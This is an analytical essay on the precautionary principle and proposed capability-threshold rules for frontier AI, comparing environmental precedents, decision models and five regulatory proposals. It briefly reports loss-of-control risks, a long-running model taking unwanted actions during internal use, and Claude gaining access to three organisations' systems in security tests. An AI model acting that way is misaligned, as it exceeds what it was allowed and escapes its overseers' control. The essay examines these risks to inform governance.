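# The precautionary principle and capability thresholds in advanced AI: what proof of safety would require

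## What is the precautionary principle, and how does it apply to advanced AI?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against serious possible harm before the harm is certain. Governments developed it for pollution, chemicals and food, and some proposals for AI now resemble it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". A capability threshold is a stated level of what a model can do. Safeguards are measures that reduce the chance or size of harm from the model, such as training methods, limits on who may use it, human monitoring and protection against theft. A developer whose model reached a threshold could not go further until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI offered this as a shared standard for all developers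 and left most of the details open, but it wants the first demonstration to address how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not use the phrase "precautionary principle", but its proposal has the same form as the most demanding version of the principle.

### Three texts

The principle grew out of a record of ignored warnings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose possible harm to the lungs decision-makers disregarded because no one had proved it. Proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) dates the principle's first international recognition to 1982, when the UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature. In 1987, ministers at a conference on the North Sea accepted that they might have to control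 the most dangerous substances before science had established a causal link.

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. Principle 15 also commits states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, according to their capabilities, but the ban on using uncertainty as an excuse is nearly all it specifies about that approach. A government that does nothing because action would be unpopular has not violated the ban. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) points out that people who take no precautions at all still comply with this wording, as long as they don't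 justify themselves by appeal to uncertainty.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger version of the principle. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), has no legal force. They held that any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment" calls for precautionary measures, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The group added that the activity's proponent, rather than the public, "should bear the burden of proof", and that whoever decides must consider every alternative, including not going ahead.

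The European Commission wanted guidance that officials could apply and that nobody could use to disguise protectionism. Under its Communication, officials may invoke the principle once they have identified a potentially dangerous effect, evaluated the science as fully as they can, and found the risk still too uncertain to determine. Their response may be anything from a research programme to a total ban. It should be proportionate, consistent with measures already in force elsewhere, and based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Officials should revise it as the science develops. The Commission denied that the aim was zero risk, and it described choosing an acceptable level of risk as an "eminently political responsibility" that scientists cannot take over.

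The European Commission was less willing than the Wingspread group to put the burden of proof on producers. European law already required companies to obtain approval before they sold drugs, pesticides or food additives, and it treated these substances as hazardous until the company had done the scientific work to show otherwise. While the risk to health remained too uncertain to evaluate, the authorities could not permit the substance except for tests. The Commission approved of this arrangement but declined to extend it to all products. It wanted officials to decide case by case whether producers of other products should have to supply the proof.

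### One structure, several strengths

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that all such wordings share a core structure, which Turner and Hartzell explain and apply. The damage condition specifies what kind of harm counts, the knowledge condition specifies how much must be known about the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy is the required response. Varying these parts produces different principles, from mild to drastic. The economist Alan Randall later expressed the same idea as a formula, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: given evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, apply a remedy more potent than R. Much of the disagreement over the precautionary principle is about where to set E, T and R.

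Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, sorted versions of the principle by strength; another author had already catalogued 19 interpretations. The weak version, which includes the Rio wording, says that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Wiener and Rogers objected that this does not tell a regulator what to do, since all decisions involve uncertainty. A second version, found in the first part of the Wingspread text, treats uncertainty as a reason to take action. A third, stronger version shifts the burden of proof, so that an activity may not proceed until its proponent has demonstrated that it poses no risk, or an acceptable one. Some writers, including Steel in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, distinguish only between weak and strong versions, where "strong" means that precaution is mandatory. But a mandatory precaution can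 be quite mild, and it need not require anyone to prove safety in advance.

American law shows how much depends on who bears the burden of proof. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the chemical benzene, that the federal agency for workplace safety had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could regulate. Without that evidence, the work could continue. New medicines face the opposite default, where missing evidence keeps the product off the market. Wiener and Rogers counted the United States as more precautionary than Europe on drug approval. The same science could therefore lead to opposite results under the two regimes, because they place the burden of proof on different parties.

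The proponent has to meet a set standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that the proponent must prove safety with absolute certainty. The choice of standard and the kind of evidence that can meet it are separate decisions, and it is hard to tell how strict a rule is if it specifies neither.

### The rule for AI: a threshold and an assurance

A precautionary rule for advanced AI takes the burden-shifting form. Above some level of capability, a developer may not train, use or release a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough. Set beside the older texts, it looks like this:

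| | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Who must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, without delay on grounds of uncertainty | Not specified |
| Wingspread Statement | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links still unproven | "Precautionary measures", of no stated kind | The proponent |
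| European Commission | Dangerous effects at odds with the chosen level of protection | A scientific evaluation that leaves the risk uncertain | From research to a ban, in proportion | The producer, for drugs, pesticides and food additives; otherwise case by case |
| AI rule | Large-scale misuse, loss of control, AI that speeds up its own development | A model at or above the capability threshold | No further training, use or release without a demonstration of safety | The developer |

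The AI rule's knowledge condition is unusual. In the environmental texts, the duty begins when someone has reason to suspect that a substance injures people or wildlife, whereas the AI rule applies once there is evidence that a model can do a certain thing, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm.

Capability thresholds use ability as a proxy for danger because developers can test ability now. Evidence of danger is harder to get. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, applied the usual conditions to AI and judged the damage condition "surely met", but doubted the knowledge condition because experts disagree so strongly about where AI is heading. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes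 slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing ability still requires someone to choose which abilities count and at what level. Turner and Hartzell identified the same difficulty in the environmental case. If the bar for a "threat" is too low, every activity qualifies, and if it is too high, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for.

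The rest of the rule depends on distinguishing the threshold from assurance. The developer's duty begins when a model crosses the threshold, and the developer fulfills that duty through assurance. Assurance means both justified confidence that a system is safe enough and the work of establishing that confidence. A model above the threshold may be safe if it has good safeguards, just as a new drug that needs approval may be harmless, and a model below the threshold may still do damage.

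A capability threshold and a standard of assurance call for different evidence and fail in different ways. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers try to find out the most it can do. To provide assurance, a developer has to show what the model will do, and what other people will manage to do with it, once the safeguards are in place. If the threshold is too high, or the tests miss an ability, the developer's duty to provide assurance never starts. If the standard of assurance is too low, the duty starts on time but the developer can satisfy it with a weak argument.

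### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Over months, the model gains a great deal of knowledge and many skills. Its developers did not program those skills individually, so they have to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

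Further training then shapes the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A person or another program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining, including methods that let a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. A measurement of ability at the end of pretraining can therefore be out of date within weeks, even without more pretraining.

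The next stage is internal use, when staff use the model for the company's own code and research. The model often works as an agent, a system that uses computers and other tools to carry out a long series of steps by itself. This stage has its own risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

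Release is the last stage. The developer may offer the model as an online service, which lets the developer watch for abuse and withdraw access. Or it may publish the weights, after which anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. A precautionary rule can place a gate before any of these stages, which the developer may not pass without permission.

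### The harms at issue

Researchers study many risks from AI, including fraud and lost jobs. A rule that halts work until someone has shown it to be safe is very restrictive, and the case for it rests on harms that could be very large and hard to undo.

One risk is misuse, where a person uses a model to build a weapon or attack computer systems. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies took precautions without proof of harm, though they still released the models. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, as the companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI tools in their operations.

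Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This can happen without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists loss of control alongside cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk whose probability and severity the company estimates. The evidence so far concerns smaller failures. For instance, OpenAI found that the persistence that lets long-running models solve hard problems also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. The larger worry is about models far more capable than today's. OpenAI extends this worry even to a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues exactly what its makers intend, because people may be unable to control what they cannot understand.

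The remaining concern is AI that speeds up its own development, as developers use each model to help build the next. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues named this as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030. Faster research adds to risk indirectly, by making misuse and loss of control harder to prevent. Developers have less time to test a model and improve its safeguards before a stronger one replaces it, and governments have less time to respond.

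These harms begin at different stages. Misuse by outsiders mostly happens after release, unless someone steals the model first. Loss of control could begin during training or internal use, and developers already take precautions against problems in their own laboratories. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code. Self-accelerating research can happen inside a company that releases nothing. European rules require approval before drugs and pesticides are sold, with an exception for tests. A similar rule for AI would let a developer run an unapproved model in its own laboratory, where both loss of control and self-accelerating research can arise.

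## Is it reasonable to make developers prove safety?

A developer knows more about its own model than any outsider. It chose the training data, has the test results, and can run more tests. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener warned that shifting the burden of proof can lead to overregulation. He still endorsed the shift, as Sunstein (2003) notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, because the proponent of an activity is best able to generate the information regulators need. Where the burden falls also affects how much information exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Arcuri that a company has a reason to study the risks if it must show safety before it may proceed. A company whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to study them.

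The developer's financial interest is another reason to make it prove safety. Steel describes the typical situation that calls for precaution as a short-term gain, often for an influential party, set against an uncertain or distant harm. A developer collects the revenue from a new model, but most of the damage from, say, an engineered epidemic would fall on people who had no say in the release and may never have used the product. The company can lose no more than it owns, which is a small part of that damage. Even an honest and well-informed developer therefore has reason to accept more risk than the public would.

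Someone also has to decide whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or to permit a dangerous one. In ordinary science, researchers guard mainly against false alarms, because a false claim distorts later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey cites several authors who argue that regulators should worry more about missing a real danger, since that can be disastrous. A regulator that wrongly holds back a safe model can permit it next year, but may never be able to correct the mistake of permitting a dangerous one, particularly if the developer has published the weights. Delay also does harm, however, and some of it is irreversible, as when people die for lack of a treatment.

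### Risks on both sides

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle, made by the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, is that precautions also do harm. He calls weak versions of the principle sensible but objects to a strong version that makes regulation mandatory whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because the possible risks of a precaution would rule it out too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Long trials that protect patients from bad drugs also keep them from getting good ones. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water might make local water systems so expensive that people dig private wells, which can contain more arsenic.

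Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at one hazard at a time. They also feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign and new technology is not.

The same objection applies to AI. A model that a regulator holds back might have found a treatment or repaired weak software. Sunstein (2024) warns in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

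The AI rule avoids the charge of giving no direction, because it specifies who must stop and what would let them start again. But it reaches a clear answer by counting only the risks of going ahead, which is the habit Sunstein criticises. A defender of the rule still has to explain why the risks of holding back should count for less.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, offered one such explanation in 2006. He started from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example that Sunstein quotes, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B looks wiser. Gardiner did not recommend maximin for every decision. He adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

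- nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that caution guarantees;
- the options that caution rules out could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are credible.

When all four hold, the paralysis disappears, because only one option risks catastrophe and avoiding it means giving up little that anyone values. Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for someone who is infinitely risk-averse. Sunstein rejects that objection where the odds really are unknown, and he suspects that AI may be such a case. He asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI will do "horrific harm" within 50 years.

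The second condition is the difficult one. Steel and Sunstein both complain that it makes the decision too easy, since anyone would make a trivial sacrifice to avoid a possible catastrophe, and real disputes involve large sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, goes further and denies that any single decision rule can capture precaution. The economist Jonathan Aldred proposed rescuing the condition by holding that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. People who believe this about human extinction can apply Gardiner's principle to AI, but those who expect AI to save millions of lives, and think those lives should be weighed against the risk, probably cannot.

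Gardiner's principle has a further problem with AI, because it depends on caution guaranteeing a tolerable minimum. A developer that stops work cannot guarantee that nobody else will build the same model. If somebody else might, the worst case is the same whether or not the developer stops, so maximin gives the developer no reason to stop.

Steel's answer to Sunstein applies whether the gains are small or large. Under what he calls proportionality, every precaution must pass two tests, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also rule it out. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test. Steel argues that ignoring threats below some minimum level of evidence would not be enough, since the evidence for the precaution's own harms may also exceed that minimum. In his example of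 preventive war, the principle cannot justify an invasion if every version that recommends it also condemns it.

Suppose a rule halts work on a model whenever there is credible evidence that the model could cause a global catastrophe. Slowing the search for new medicines is a real harm, but it is not a global catastrophe, so the rule would not also forbid the halt on that ground. But if there is equally credible evidence that the halt would let a reckless competitor cause the catastrophe instead, the rule fails the consistency test and must be changed to require stronger evidence or a different precaution. The precaution must also be efficient, so a ban is excessive if monitoring and access limits would meet the safety target.

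This refutes the claim that a strong precautionary principle must contradict itself. But someone still has to choose the safety target, and neither test establishes whether a precaution's benefits justify its burdens. A precaution can pass the consistency test however large its burdens are, as long as they fall short of the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The efficiency test only identifies the least burdensome of the precautions that pass.

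### A simple decision rule

To weigh the price, suppose a developer can go ahead with a model now or wait a year while it does more safety work. Let *b* be what it gains by going ahead now rather than waiting, leaving catastrophe aside. A catastrophe would cost *L*. Its probability is *p* if the developer goes ahead now and *q* if it waits. The expected value of going ahead is *b* − *pL*, and the expected value of waiting is −*qL*. Going ahead is better only if *b* − *pL* is greater than −*qL*, which rearranges to:

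(*p* − *q*)*L* < *b*

The left side is the expected harm that waiting would prevent, and the right side is the loss from waiting. If *b* = 1 and *L* = 10,000, a catastrophe is ten thousand times as bad as the delay, and the two sides are equal when waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 10,000, or a hundredth of a percentage point. If a year of work would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.5%, waiting prevents an expected loss of 50 and causes a loss of 1, so the developer should wait.

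The developer may calculate differently. Suppose it would receive the whole gain of 1 but could lose at most 100 before going bankrupt. By its own reckoning, the same year of work prevents an expected loss of only 0.5, so it should go ahead. Even though everyone in this example is informed and honest, the two answers differ because the developer leaves out most of the loss, which is a good reason not to let it be the only judge.

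Nobody knows *p* or *q* precisely, but we can apply the rule without precise values if we know whether waiting would reduce the risk by more than *b*/*L*. This is a form of what Sunstein calls breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it even if they know nothing about where in that range the benefits fall. He adds that the method fails when the possible harms range from nothing to extinction and the possible gains are just as open-ended.

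Much also depends on the value of *L*. If *L* is 10 million instead of 10,000, a reduction of one in ten million would justify the delay, and no test could detect a difference that small. Anyone can get the answer they want by choosing *L*. Sunstein warns that a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend so much on eliminating the first that it had nothing left for less extreme but very likely harms.

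The argument from lost benefits is an argument that *b* is large. If *b* is 100 rather than 1, the reduction from 1% to 0.5% no longer justifies the wait, because it prevents an expected loss of 50 while the delay loses 100. But *b* should include only what is lost through delay, not the whole value of the technology, because most of the benefits of a model that arrives a year late still arrive. Some don't, as with patients who die during that year, and these losses grow as the wait gets longer. Each extra month of safety work also probably does less good than the month before. At some point another month of waiting does more harm than it prevents, so a reasonable rule needs a way for the waiting to end.

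The decision rule covers only the choice between now and later. If waiting would not reduce the risk, *p* equals *q* and there is no reason to wait, however high the risk is. The developer then has to decide whether to build the model at all, by comparing *pL* with the model's total value.

Some philosophers would also give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities imply. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for doing this: people should decide pessimistically when they cannot assign precise probabilities, and worse outcomes deserve extra attention in themselves. Better estimates of the risk would remove the first reason but not the second, so the distinction affects how long caution should last.

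### If a less careful rival goes first

Now suppose the developer has a less careful rival. If the developer waits, there is a 50% chance that the rival will go first, with a 2% risk of catastrophe. This raises the risk after waiting from 0.5% to 1.25%, the average of 0.5% and 2%, which is higher than the 1% risk of going ahead now. With *b* = 1 and *L* = 10,000 as before, the developer should go ahead. On these figures, going ahead is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival goes first exceeds about one in three.

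This calculation assumes that going first stops the rival. If the rival has a 50% chance of building its own model whatever the developer does, the rival's risk is present in both cases and nearly cancels out. Waiting then prevents an expected loss of about 49.5, so the developer should wait after all. The argument that someone worse will build it anyway is therefore incomplete unless the developer shows that its own model would prevent the rival's or make the rival's safer. Releasing a stronger model might instead make the rival hurry.

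Rivals also respond to each other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If your country builds it first, the risk of extinction is 50%. If the other country does, the risk is 60%, and if people survive, they live in a world order you like less. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. You do better to rush if you expect the other country to rush, but if you expect it to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that.

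Carlsmith's example of an AI race is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A stag hunt is more hopeful because an agreement that both sides believe in can hold without changing what either wants. But in a stag hunt, a government can also bring about a race by assuming that one is inevitable. Carlsmith admits that the real situation could be worse than either game. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever anyone else does, and it would not want an agreement to slow down.

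Within one country, competition is a reason for a legal rule, because a developer that waits alone may fall behind its competitors, while a law can make all of them wait. Carlsmith considers this kind of coordination a basic function of the state. He thinks that a private company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those now expected in nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the company has met clear standards.

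A national law does not bind foreign developers, so opponents of strict rules in the United States often bring up China. If American developers stop and Chinese developers do not, the United States may give up influence over the technology without making anyone safer. Carlsmith lists ceding ground to authoritarian governments among his main worries about restraint. A country that is ahead can use its lead to do safety work without falling behind, but only until the lead runs out. To slow down for longer, it needs an agreement with other countries, and enforcing one could dangerously concentrate power over AI in very few hands. Carlsmith still favours building the means to slow down, though he accepts that the drawbacks of slowing down might sometimes outweigh the benefits even while a serious risk remains.

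Competition from China therefore weakens the case for a strict national rule. How much it does so depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are, how careful they are, and whether their government would slow down if others did.

### Waiting in order to learn

The decision rule treats waiting as time for safety work, but waiting can also give people time to find out whether the danger is real. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop land when nobody yet knows the value of leaving it alone. Waiting a year keeps the option to develop the land, whereas developing it now is irreversible. This gives waiting an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

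Studying a model before deciding whether to release it can be worth much more than releasing it immediately. Suppose a model is worth 150, but there is a 1% chance that releasing it would cause a catastrophe costing 10,000. Releasing it now has an expected value of 150 − 100 = 50. Never releasing it is worth 0, so if those are the only choices, the developer should release it. But suppose a year's study, at a cost of 1, would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. There is a 99% chance that the developer would find it safe, release it and gain 149, and a 1% chance that it would abandon the model and lose only the 1 spent on the study. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 147.5, nearly three times that of immediate release.

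If the study revealed nothing, the developer would face the same gamble a year later and would have lost 1 by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay has this value only when there is uncertainty, something irreversible and a chance to learn. A moratorium during which nobody did any research would therefore not have it.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) correct the misreading that Arrow and Fisher concluded people should never take irreversible steps. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the chance to learn always strengthens the case for waiting, but a large enough immediate gain can still outweigh it. The result also depends on how people get the knowledge. Botanists can study the plants in a forest without clearing it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil. Fisher and Hanemann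 agree that the case for some development becomes stronger when people can learn only by developing.

AI research has both kinds of learning. Researchers can improve their tests and study existing models without training a stronger one. But OpenAI discovered some of its long-running model's failures only after staff began to use it. For such cases, Fisher and Hanemann advise asking how much development the learning requires. If limited use inside a sealed system would reveal most of what people need to know, that is a reason to permit such use, but it does little to justify a worldwide release.

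Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD points out that in climate policy, people can undo neither their spending on emissions cuts nor the warming that occurs while they wait. In AI, publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and giving up a national lead may be too.

### Does a demand for proof amount to a ban?

Critics of the AI rule object that nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe, so a law demanding proof would in effect ban development if officials enforced it literally. Under looser enforcement, the critics expect useless requirements. Developers might have to submit thousands of pages that only the largest companies can afford to write, or prove some narrow point, such as that a model never produces a particular insult.

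Supporters reply that developers would have to provide evidence of safety, not proof. No drug company proves that its product can never hurt anyone. Some would also divide the burden. In the scheme the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Arcuri, those who want to regulate must first offer some evidence of serious harm, and only then must the technology's proponent supply information to win approval. For AI, a model's crossing a capability threshold can serve as that initial evidence.

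Taking precautions on incomplete evidence does not have to stop all work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic released new models with added safeguards in 2025 when they were unsure whether the models had crossed the companies' capability thresholds.

The reply answers the literal version of the objection, but it does not fully answer a more modest one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single joint project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. It recommends that the project's technical teams present a safety case to the board before they pass each of a series of thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The paper concedes that watertight safety cases for very advanced models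 may not be possible before anyone can train those models, but it still recommends strict adherence to the standard.

Sunstein wrote about burdens of proof in general that "everything depends on what those with the burden of proof must show". If developers must show evidence of safety that nobody can yet obtain, the rule bans their models until somebody can. Supporters should admit that this is a real drawback. Unlike a permanent ban, it can end if the science improves. If researchers can obtain the evidence from weaker models, a strict standard gives developers a strong reason to pay for that research. If they can obtain it only by training the forbidden model, the ban could never end under the rule, and supporters would have to allow some contained training or defend an outright ban on its merits.

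*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, recommends regulating specific uses of AI case by case instead. It argues that risk frameworks based on the precautionary principle were developed around an older kind of AI, which analysed large sets of data, and are poorly suited to generative models such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

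Regulating applications has a clear advantage for ordinary harms. People can use the same model to write poems, screen job applicants or advise doctors, and a regulator who knows the setting can judge the danger better than one who has to imagine every use in advance. This approach would also leave harmless uses alone, which keeps *b* small. But it begins only when somebody applies the model, so it would not stop a thief who uses stolen weights without approval, or a model that escapes control during training, before it has any application.

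## What would the rule have to say?

Anyone who wants to regulate models themselves, and not only their uses, has to write a text that officials can enforce. As the advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, principles alone "seldom make for useful legislative text". A draft of the AI rule has to settle at least seven things:

1. which developers it covers;
2. what triggers the duty, such as a level of capability or an amount of computation;
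3. which gate stays shut until the developer has met the duty;
4. what the developer must show;
5. to what standard, meaning how low the risk must be and how sure the judge must be of it;
6. who decides;
7. what happens while the answer is uncertain.

The rule also needs a procedure for revising the threshold, since models and safeguards both change quickly. If the drafters omit one of these clauses, somebody else has to supply it later. For example, a law that requires "sufficient safeguards" but doesn't say who judges them leaves each developer to judge its own.

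### Five proposals

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) develops an earlier suggestion by prominent AI researchers that companies should have to show that their work is safe before they proceed. In this scheme, a regulator lists the kinds of risk that matter and sets an upper limit for each. The developer has to show that its work keeps each risk below the limit.

Two of the later proposals come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, sets out legal duties for large developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law with five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the pace of development.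 OpenAI published two principles the same day: safeguards at each capability threshold, and "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".

The last proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

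In the table, "blank" means that the proposal does not settle the point. The last column follows the sponsors' summaries and press reports.

| | *Affirmative safety* | Anthropic | Amodei | OpenAI | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of "high-risk" AI; cut-off blank | Large developers, by computation and money | Frontier companies; cut-off blank | Blank | Any person or organisation |
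| Trigger | Blank | Computation; perhaps capability later | Capability thresholds; levels blank | Capability thresholds; levels blank | Superhuman ability in most domains, or power to disempower humanity |
| Gate | Development and deployment | Deployment, mostly after the event | Training, internal use, release, and work on a successor | Blank ("progress") | Development and deployment |
| What to show | Each risk is below its limit | Nothing in order to proceed; must assess and publish remaining risk | Safety has improved along with capability | "Sufficient safeguards", first for monitoring | Nothing lifts the ban; otherwise left to the regulator |
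| Standard | Sample limits from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000; period blank | No "significant risk"; number blank | No unacceptable risk; number blank | Blank | Left to the regulator |
| Who decides | A regulator | An agency, possibly through a court | A regulator, with licensed testers | Blank | A new Department of AI |
| If uncertain | Gate shut | Gate open, unless required evidence is missing | Unclear, apart from a fixed wait | Gate shut, by implication | Shut during the pause; blank afterwards |
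| Revision | Blank | Yearly review of coverage | An agency sets thresholds; timetable blank | Limits rise with confidence; procedure blank | Blank |

OpenAI's proposal has the most gaps. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot". The proposal names perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick, but it doesn't set a level.

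Anthropic's framework is the most exact about which developers it covers. It applies only to those that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations in training, and that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with $400 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt, no matter how dangerous its model was.

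Sanders and Casar exempt nobody, so their bill depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence, and they have published two versions of that definition. In their one-page summary, a system counts if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. In the press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it must exceed human performance across most domains. Only the first wording would ban a model that equals people at many tasks. Amodei writes that AI is already surpassing people "in domain after domain", so the first wording might outlaw models that people use today. Developers would need to know which version applies, since the bill provides for up to 20 years in prison.

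Only *Affirmative safety* gives numbers for acceptable risk, and Wasil and colleagues offer them as illustrations. Their sample limit is 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. They do not specify whether the limit applies to a year, a model or a company. American reactor designers, by contrast, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. If each new model is allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000 and developers release 50 a year, the risk from one year's models is about 1 in 2,000. If the limit covers the whole industry for a year, each model must be about 50 times safer.

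A clause can also look complete but be unusable. OpenAI published a separate blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the blueprint's most important requirements, including risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

### Which gate should the rule close?

A rule is easiest to enforce at release, because release is public and testers can by then examine the finished model. But a rule that applies only at release does not cover anything that happens earlier. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* notes Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations during the company's own cybersecurity tests.

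A gate before training would come early enough, but the regulator would have to rule on a model that does not yet exist. The developer can report how much computation it plans to use and what its last model could do, and it can train small trial versions and extrapolate from them. The regulator could still approve a dangerous model if the forecast of its capabilities is too low, or block a harmless one if the forecast is too high.

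Amodei would block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety improved to match, as WPXI quotes him in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No model has reached any threshold before its training begins, so to apply this rule to training, a regulator would have to act on a forecast of the model's capabilities, or test the model during training and be ready to stop the run.

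A developer can show some things before training, but they concern the laboratory more than the model. It can demonstrate that thieves would struggle to copy the weights, that the training computers have no route to the internet, and that somebody can halt the run. As a partial example, Anthropic recently postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to strengthen security and improve alignment, and it created tightly restricted computing clusters to make theft harder.

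It therefore makes sense to require different evidence at several gates. Before training, the developer would show that it can contain whatever it produces. Before internal use, it would present tests of the finished model, and before release it would add what its staff had learned from using the model. Publishing the weights should require the strongest evidence because it is irreversible. Amodei's proposal comes closest to this arrangement. According to the technology site Diario TI, he wants companies to assess risk whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and he would let regulators block training, internal use or release.

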